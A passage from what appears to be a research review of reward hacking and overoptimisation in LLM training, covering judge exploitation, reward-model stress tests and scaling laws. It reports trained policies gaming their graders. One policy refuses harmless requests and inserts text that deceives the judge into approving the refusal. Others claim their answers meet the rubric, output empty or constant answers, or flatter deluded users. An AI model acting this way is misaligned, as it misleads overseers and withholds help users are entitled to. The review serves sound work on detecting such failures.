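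*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Both measures miss whatever the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

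This is unsurprising because 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer included something, and only 8.6 per cent to whether its claims were true or unwanted material was absent. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list the facts it should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later found the same reversal across several seeds.

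A rubric can also stop distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that gained credit by asserting that their responses were correct or met the rubric. On 41.2 per cent of prompts, all eight responses sampled from one trained policy received full marks, so the rubric gave GRPO no training signal on those prompts. In a second grading, the researchers made the judge quote supporting text for each criterion and removed credit when the quotation was missing or only a heading.

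### Judges that reason before grading

In the mathematics experiments, judges that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool. Those judges only had to compare an answer with a reference, and judging an essay may need more thought. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge a better source of reward on general user requests.

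They adapted Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these grades to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade directly. Reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

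1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's grade and s the gold grade. A grade two points off earns 0.95, and an invalid grade earns −1.

On new answers, the two types of judge agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the two reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top grade from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's grades rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

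The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests and to add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The policy was exploiting the gold judge too, so a developer who compared only proxy and gold grades would have called the training a success. Several rewrites of the gold judge's prompt, aimed at this pattern, did not stop the exploitation.

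The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. The policy scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to deceive the judge. It scored 90.8 in creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen policies trained with single-answer grades did not score as well, so the starting model matters. Still, a high score from a judge that was not used in training is weak evidence of quality if nobody reads the answers.

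Wang and colleagues call this evaluator-level exploitation, because the policy manipulates the judge instead of exaggerating a feature, such as length, that the judge scores highly.

In further runs, reasoning judges lost their apparent advantage when they were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Gold grades then fell as they did with non-reasoning judges, although skipping the imitation had lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point. Policies also exploited a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that averaged 200. Giving the largest non-reasoning judge a rubric written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent exploitation.

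Imitating the gold judge may pass on its blind spots along with its standards, so a policy that learns to fool one judge could fool both. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from better judgement and how much from shared blind spots. Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the policy.

### Checking the judge's criticisms

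A judge can point to a specific fault in a proof, and a second reader can check whether it is there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used this to train a proof-writing model. Mathematicians first graded machine-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the error in its predicted grade, if it followed the required format.

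Under this reward, the verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it listed. The mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing faults now lowered the reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself produced the quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than new grades from experts would be.

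The prover, the model that writes the proofs, also had to assess its own work. If the format was right, its reward was

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the grade that the prover gave itself, and m the meta-verification score for its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s is 0. A prover that calls it perfect earns nothing, and one that admits the failure and correctly explains it earns 0.24. A perfect proof that the prover recognises as perfect earns 1. The Llama policy gained by misleading its judge about its own answer, whereas here false praise costs reward as long as the verifier grades the proof correctly. The prover does best by finding its mistakes and fixing them before it finishes.

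As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a fixed verifier would pass more and more flawed proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label each proof, they had the verifier analyse it many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof got a low grade only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses behind that grade, and full marks only if it confirmed none of the reported faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. If one analysis finds a subtle error 30 per cent of the time, eight independent analyses all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. Analyses by the same model are not independent, so the gain is smaller. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

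Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the main result does not depend on the verifier's scores. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For these contests, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore show that the whole system works, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed to training. The model is also far larger than those in the other experiments on judges.

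### Rewarding agreement with itself

The proof verifier relied on mathematicians' judgements of real proofs. A reward that is easier to obtain uses the policy's own majority vote instead of any outside judgement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each question, treated the most common final answer as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to each response that matched it.

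This can work for a while if the policy is usually right. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved on mathematics and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B improved only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every question. In one example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It received a reward of 1.0 because every response agreed.

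When responses are rewarded for matching the majority answer, the average reward is 0.6 if 60 per cent of them give the right answer. If they all answer "0" whatever the question, the average is 1, so the reward favours a policy that ignores the question. Once every response agrees, all the advantages are zero and the reward can't move the policy back.

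## Testing a reward model before training against it

A training run can appear normal for hundreds of steps before the policy collapses, and by then the developer has paid for most of the run. Many of the weaknesses that policies exploit are easy to measure before training. For example, one query is enough to discover that a reward model gives blank lines a score of 0.65. Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but that set rarely includes such cases, and even perfect accuracy on it doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

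### What accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one such benchmark, found that a higher score can make little difference to the trained policy. Six reward models built on the language model Tulu 8B scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO all averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests.

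One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through the *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy itself gives to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

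v^(−1/3)

where v is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. If v is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's answers to a prompt are good, 30 per cent are fair and 40 per cent are poor, with gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A "flat" reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. It ranks every pair correctly, but it uses most of its range to score gibberish that the policy never writes. A "steep" reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.2. It scores poor answers above fair ones, so it ranks only 64 per cent of the policy's pairs correctly.

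Ten updates under the logit rule from Shang and colleagues, with a step size of 2, raise the average gold reward from 0.45 to 0.47 with the flat model and to 0.96 with the steep one. The steep model's mistake does no harm here because fair and poor answers both score below the policy's average of 0.38, so training makes both rarer. If the steep model had overrated poor answers instead, training would have made them more common just as quickly.

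GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would hide much of this difference but also magnify any irrelevant variation in the flat model's scores, such as a slight preference for certain wording.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained it with RLOO, which does not rescale scores in this way, and used a larger reward model's scores as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from an existing dataset, and built a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

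| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training against one of the trained proxies worked better than training against the uncompressed gold reward, though with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the six models, the increase in gold reward during the first epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation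 does not establish a general rule, because there were only six models and the researchers built one of them to separate accuracy from variance.

High reward variance does not guarantee a higher gold reward either. Among four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. Variance also depends on the policy being trained, so the best of the four models differed between policies.

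Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, as in the steep model's mistake. They trained four policies against each of 13 reward models, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did. Even so, its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports similarly low rank correlations, from 0.03 to 0.37, between three benchmarks of personal preferences and PPO results.

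A developer should measure both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and treat good results as a reason to continue testing.

### Edits that should or should not change the score

The answers in an accuracy test all come from models that were not optimized to raise the reward model's score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models with increasingly strong attacks, starting with simple edits to existing solutions. The models included Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step. A solution's score was its last step score for Skywork and its lowest step score for Qwen. GPT-4o made the edits, and the researchers discarded those that did not make the intended change. The table gives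 the average change in score.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to another question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |

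Both models pass the tests with harmless edits. With harmful edits, Skywork's score hardly changes when the edit introduces a false assumption, and neither model's score drops much when the solution belongs to a different question.

The paper contradicts itself on that last edit. Its main text reports that Skywork reliably penalises mismatched questions, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen's scores hardly change. The averages in the table, which come from the appendix, suggest the opposite. With an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15 per cent of Skywork's changes could be −0.8 or lower. A developer who plans to use either model should therefore repeat this test.

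A reward model can pass a rewording test and still give higher scores to solutions with added steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions in three ways that left the answer's correctness unchanged. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly". Added steps raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of solutions. Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, was more sensitive to order. Reordering raised its score by more than a tenth in 32.8 per cent of solutions, and the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

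These percentages overstate the danger somewhat, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. Shihab and colleagues analyzed averaged step scores, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen's lowest step score, which adding steps cannot raise. The developer therefore has to test the complete reward, including the rule that combines the step scores.

### Searching for strings that raise the score

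Edits test only the weaknesses that someone has thought of. Tiwari and colleagues next used the reward models' gradients to search for short strings of tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions. They optimised the strings on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems and tried them on eight more from AIME 2025.

The search succeeded against the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, raising its average score on the new solutions from about 0.3 to above 0.9. The 7-billion-parameter version's score changed only a little, and the strings did not raise Qwen's scores on new solutions at all. The comparison between models is rough because each set had only eight solutions. The search also needs access to the reward model's weights, and it produces strings that a policy may never write. It shows how far the score can be pushed, but is little help in predicting how soon training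 would push it that far.

### A short training run

In their last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the process reward as the only reward. They did this once with the small Skywork process reward model and once with Qwen's.

Against Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Against Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no error and so scores highly even when a solution's score is that of its worst step.

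The token search found no way to exploit Qwen's reward model, but that model failed faster than Skywork's in the training run. The search only added tokens to full solutions, so it never tested near-empty responses, which earned the highest reward.

To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rephrasing should not lower them. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered the average to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43 per cent, of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style.

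The other 57 per cent does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a rephrased solution keeps its structure and its wrong claims, which the reward model may also be overrating. The calculation also assumes that rephrasing by itself does not lower the score. A developer can check this by also rephrasing the untrained policy's answers. If their average score fell by 0.02, as it did for the larger Skywork model in the edit test, the rephrased answers would have gained 0.472 − 0.226 = 0.246 from training. The remaining 0.149, or 38 per cent of the total gain, would be due to style.

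The training runs in *Reward Under Attack* are too small to support the general conclusion in its plain-language summary that current graders "act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance to earn reward through correct reasoning, and any large rise in score was bound to be mostly exploitation. On easier problems, Cheng and colleagues' policies improved for a long time under process rewards alone before they collapsed. A fairer trial uses problems that the policy solves some of the time, and the same combination of rewards as the planned run.

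The test should also use the same training settings as the planned run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding tasks where the policy could pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. It defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half the sampled programs exploited the flaw. The rate of exploitation before training was a poor predictor of the onset. Sampling more programs per problem or putting easy problems first could make the onset earlier, and it also varied between runs that differed only in random seed.

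Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start exploiting its reward under eight other training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator needs a program that checks each answer for the exploit. Such a program is easy to write for a known flaw in a test harness, but with a learned reward the developer must first find out what the exploit looks like. Without such a forecast, a short run that stays healthy does not show whether a longer one would.

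### Best-of-n as a probe

A developer can apply some optimisation pressure without training by sampling *n* answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. If the gold reward of the chosen answer rises and then falls as *n* grows, the reward model overrates something the policy already writes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this pattern as common.

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the policy's answers are careful, 65 per cent are rough, and 5 per cent are padded and overrated. The answer chosen from a sample of n is careful if the sample contains at least one careful answer and no padded one, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ. The average gold reward equals this probability: 0.30 for one answer, 0.66 for six, 0.44 for 16 and 0.04 for 64. Sixty-four answers per prompt are enough to estimate the whole curve, since smaller samples can be drawn from them.

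Best-of-n is much less likely to reveal a problem with rare answers. If the policy writes a padded answer once in 2,000 attempts, a sample of 64 contains one only 3 per cent of the time, but training can still make it common. Best-of-n also can't detect a reward model that makes training slow. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores matters. In experiments, *RewardBench 2* found that reward models built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged behind in PPO.

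### An archive of failures

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for edits that make a correct solution wrong but still raise its score. They divided possible edits into 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths, and kept the worst failure found in each. A search for only the largest error, by contrast, tends to return many versions of the same one.

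When the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were averaged, the search on grade-school problems found 44 failures in ten of the cells. The largest raised the score by 0.294, and most added plausible checking steps after a wrong answer. When the lowest step score was used instead of the average, only one failure remained. On harder problems from MATH-500, using the lowest score still allowed 19 failures, but none raised the score by more than 0.020, while the largest failure under averaging raised it by 0.232. The size of the failures is therefore more informative than their number.

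It is tempting to conclude that a reward model is nearly safe once its developer has found and repaired the failures in almost every cell. Shihab and Afrin proved that this does not follow. If a share ρ of the cells has remaining failures no larger than ε, and those in the other cells are no larger than U, then the average over cells is at most

ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U

but the worst failure can still be as large as U. In a simulated grid with known failure sizes, repairing 96 per cent of the cells reduced their failures to 0.017, while the worst one elsewhere was 0.616. The average was then at most 0.04. For a policy in training, the average is little comfort, because optimisation favours whichever failure pays most.

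To put a limit on the worst case, the developer would also need to know that every possible attack is close to one already tested and that similar attacks produce similar gains. Nobody knows how to establish either for ordinary text. The grid also omits whole types of failure. For example, none of its five kinds of edit deletes the solution, so the archive could not have revealed that the same Qwen model gives full marks to an opening sentence alone.

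An archive is still useful as a record of what the developer has tested, and filling it doesn't require a sophisticated search. Trying every cell in turn found failures in 12 of the 25 cells, two more than the specialised search found with the same number of attempts. The developer can later use the failures as training examples to repair the reward model.

### Having a prompt describe the exploit

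Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, produce a written description of what a policy would learn, which other probes leave the developer to work out. They optimise the policy's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task, instead of its parameters. A strong language model reads some tasks, the policy's answers and their rewards, then proposes a new prompt. If the policy gets more reward with the new prompt, that prompt joins a pool of candidates for further revision. When an optimised prompt makes the policy exploit the reward, the developer can usually read the instruction responsible.

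They tried this with Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tasks with known flaws. In one, the policy had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and criticise its own links. A language-model judge graded the chain but also read the criticism, so the policy could score higher by insisting that every link was valid. The other tasks rewarded the policy for following hints to wrong answers and for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. When the policy exploited these rewards often, the optimised prompts described the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning of policies trained by reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also needed about 20 to 160 times as many answers from the policy.

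In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so the method can miss exploits that training would find. The strong models also tended not to propose exploits until the researchers explicitly asked for them. Biddulph and Carroll tested only one policy and only exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A few prompts produced the exploit without describing it, which can happen when the untrained policy already behaves in the way that earns the most reward. A harmless prompt is therefore only weak evidence that the reward model has no flaw, though a prompt that clearly describes an exploit is strong evidence that it has one.

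### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests can rule out a reward model within minutes, so they should come first:

1. Score replies that contain no work, such as a blank line, a polite phrase, an opening sentence or a bare guess, using the exact prompt and scoring rule planned for training. If any of them scores higher than a typical honest attempt, change the reward before testing further.
2. Sample 64 answers to each of a few hundred training prompts and obtain gold judgements for some of them. These samples give the accuracy on the policy's own answers, the reward variance and the best-of-n curve. The gold judgements must include the highest-scoring answers, since those are the ones that training will make more common.
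3. Edit the same answers. Rewording and harmless reordering should leave the score alone, extra steps should not raise it, and wrong numbers or a different question should lower it sharply. Keep every failure, with its size.
4. Optimise a prompt against the reward, ask explicitly for exploits, and read the result.
5. Train briefly with the planned settings on problems that the policy sometimes solves, using several random seeds. Compare the reward with gold judgements, read the highest-scoring answers, and rephrase answers from before and after training.

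The token search is optional. It requires the reward model's weights, and in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments the model that resisted the search best collapsed fastest in training. If the developer changes the reward, even just from an average to a minimum, the earlier results no longer apply and the developer repeats the tests, starting with the blank line.

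## Deciding how hard to optimise

Tests before training miss some of a reward model's errors, and these errors matter more the harder a policy optimises the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI saw this early on, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using a preference reward model, let some move further from the starting policy than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation. With more, the reward model's score kept rising, but people liked the summaries less.

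### Two curves for the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could trace this rise and fall in detail because their gold reward came from a model. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each comparison, and trained the proxies on 90,000 such comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, leaving out the KL penalty in nearly all the PPO runs.

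They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so 16 samples give 1.84. The average gold reward R, which starts at zero, fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

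The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak lies at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (The paper's plot of maximum scores gives a/2b as the height, but that is the position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak lies at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

and its height is b times that distance.

The paper shows its coefficients only as points on plots, so the round values here are illustrative. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the gold reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 147 samples. The reward is 0.72 with 16 samples and 0.53 with 60,000. With a = 0.45 and b = 0.15, the gold reward from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.11 when d = 7.4, a KL divergence of 55, and falls back to its starting level at a divergence of about 400.

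The coefficients cancel when each curve's distance and gain are divided by their values at its peak. If u is the scaled distance, the share of the peak gain is u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
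| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the possible gain. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that stops at 70 per cent of the ideal number of steps loses about 5 per cent of the gain, while one that trains for twice the ideal number loses 39 per cent.

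These are smooth averages over many prompts, and they don't describe a sudden collapse. Cheng and colleagues' policy trained without trouble for hundreds of gradient steps, then collapsed within five. A developer who sums scores across reasoning steps, or whose policy has begun to write near-empty answers, can't count on a gradual decline after the peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient *a* worked for reward models of every size, while *b* fell steadily as the models grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, so a small change in *b* moves it a long way. In the illustrative case, lowering *b* from 0.15 to 0.125 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 181 and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.68.

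More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of all sizes barely did better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the policy with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. This suggests that a developer can use a smaller policy to find the stopping point, though a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence for that.

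All these measurements probably make optimisation look safer than it is. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their method gives a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. Errors that the two models share do not show up in the gap between their scores.

They had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows like

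√( min( log M, K ) )

More optimisation helps until the KL divergence reaches a limit set by the number of preference comparisons. Beyond that limit, the comparisons do not contain enough information to support further optimisation. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data raises it by the same amount.

The proof assumes that the answers' gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises to new ones. So the researchers also tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the best n for each proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted nearly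 as well.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), it rises by only 40 per cent when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, which was the whole range of the experiment. The formula does not give developers a KL limit they can use directly for PPO or GRPO, because Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy.

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the peak is better established than the exact shape of the decline. A correction for answer length did not remove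 the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Several shorter rounds

A developer can also stop early, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their curve to estimate what this gains. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same, the rounds add up to

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

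The last term is the benefit of splitting the run into rounds. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, and going from three to four adds 0.29 · b · d, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences, though some overoptimisation remained. Returns diminished, as the formula predicts, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round.

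The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which gave the worst results. Overoptimised policies were hard to recover, and their outputs lost variety, which left later rounds little to improve. The best results came from restarting every round from the original fine-tuned policy and training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds. The developer keeps the better reward model and discards the overoptimised policy, so each round requires a full training run.

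### Why a KL limit does not carry over

Stopping at a set KL divergence is easy to automate because it needs no gold judgements, but the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the optimisation method. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, or change its behaviour sharply with a small, targeted shift. When results were compared by proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

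*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence rose from 0.001 to 0.007 over the same steps. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

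A divergence of 0.007 for whole answers could hardly explain this difference. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2), which is 6 percentage points here. With so few questions, chance could account for part of the difference, and accuracy can change by more than this limit if the policy always picks its most probable token. More likely, the logged figure is an average per token, as in much GRPO software. A 500-token answer would then have a divergence of about 3.6. Before copying a KL limit from another project, a developer has to know whether it applies per token or per answer.

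### Can any proxy be safe however hard the policy optimises it?

Skalse and colleagues proved that some change of policy almost always raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible answers, so moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average in proportion to the difference between their rewards. If there are only two possible answers, the proxy only has to rank them correctly, but with three or more, the differences between its rewards must also be in the same proportions as the true differences. Otherwise, some combination of shifts raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward.

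In the earlier example, where careful answers get a proxy reward of 1 and padded answers get 3, moving one percentage point of probability from careful to padded answers raises the average proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the average gold reward by 0.01. Any smaller shift also raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, so keeping the policy close to its starting point does not make the proxy unhackable.

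The theorem requires a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, some proxies are unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Ten saved checkpoints are such a set, and a flawed proxy may happen to rank all ten correctly, but that doesn't show it will rank an eleventh correctly.

Safety against every policy is impossible to achieve, so theorists later studied what a penalty can guarantee if the reward model's errors have a particular form.

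### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation of reward model errors depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. With such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no more useful than it.

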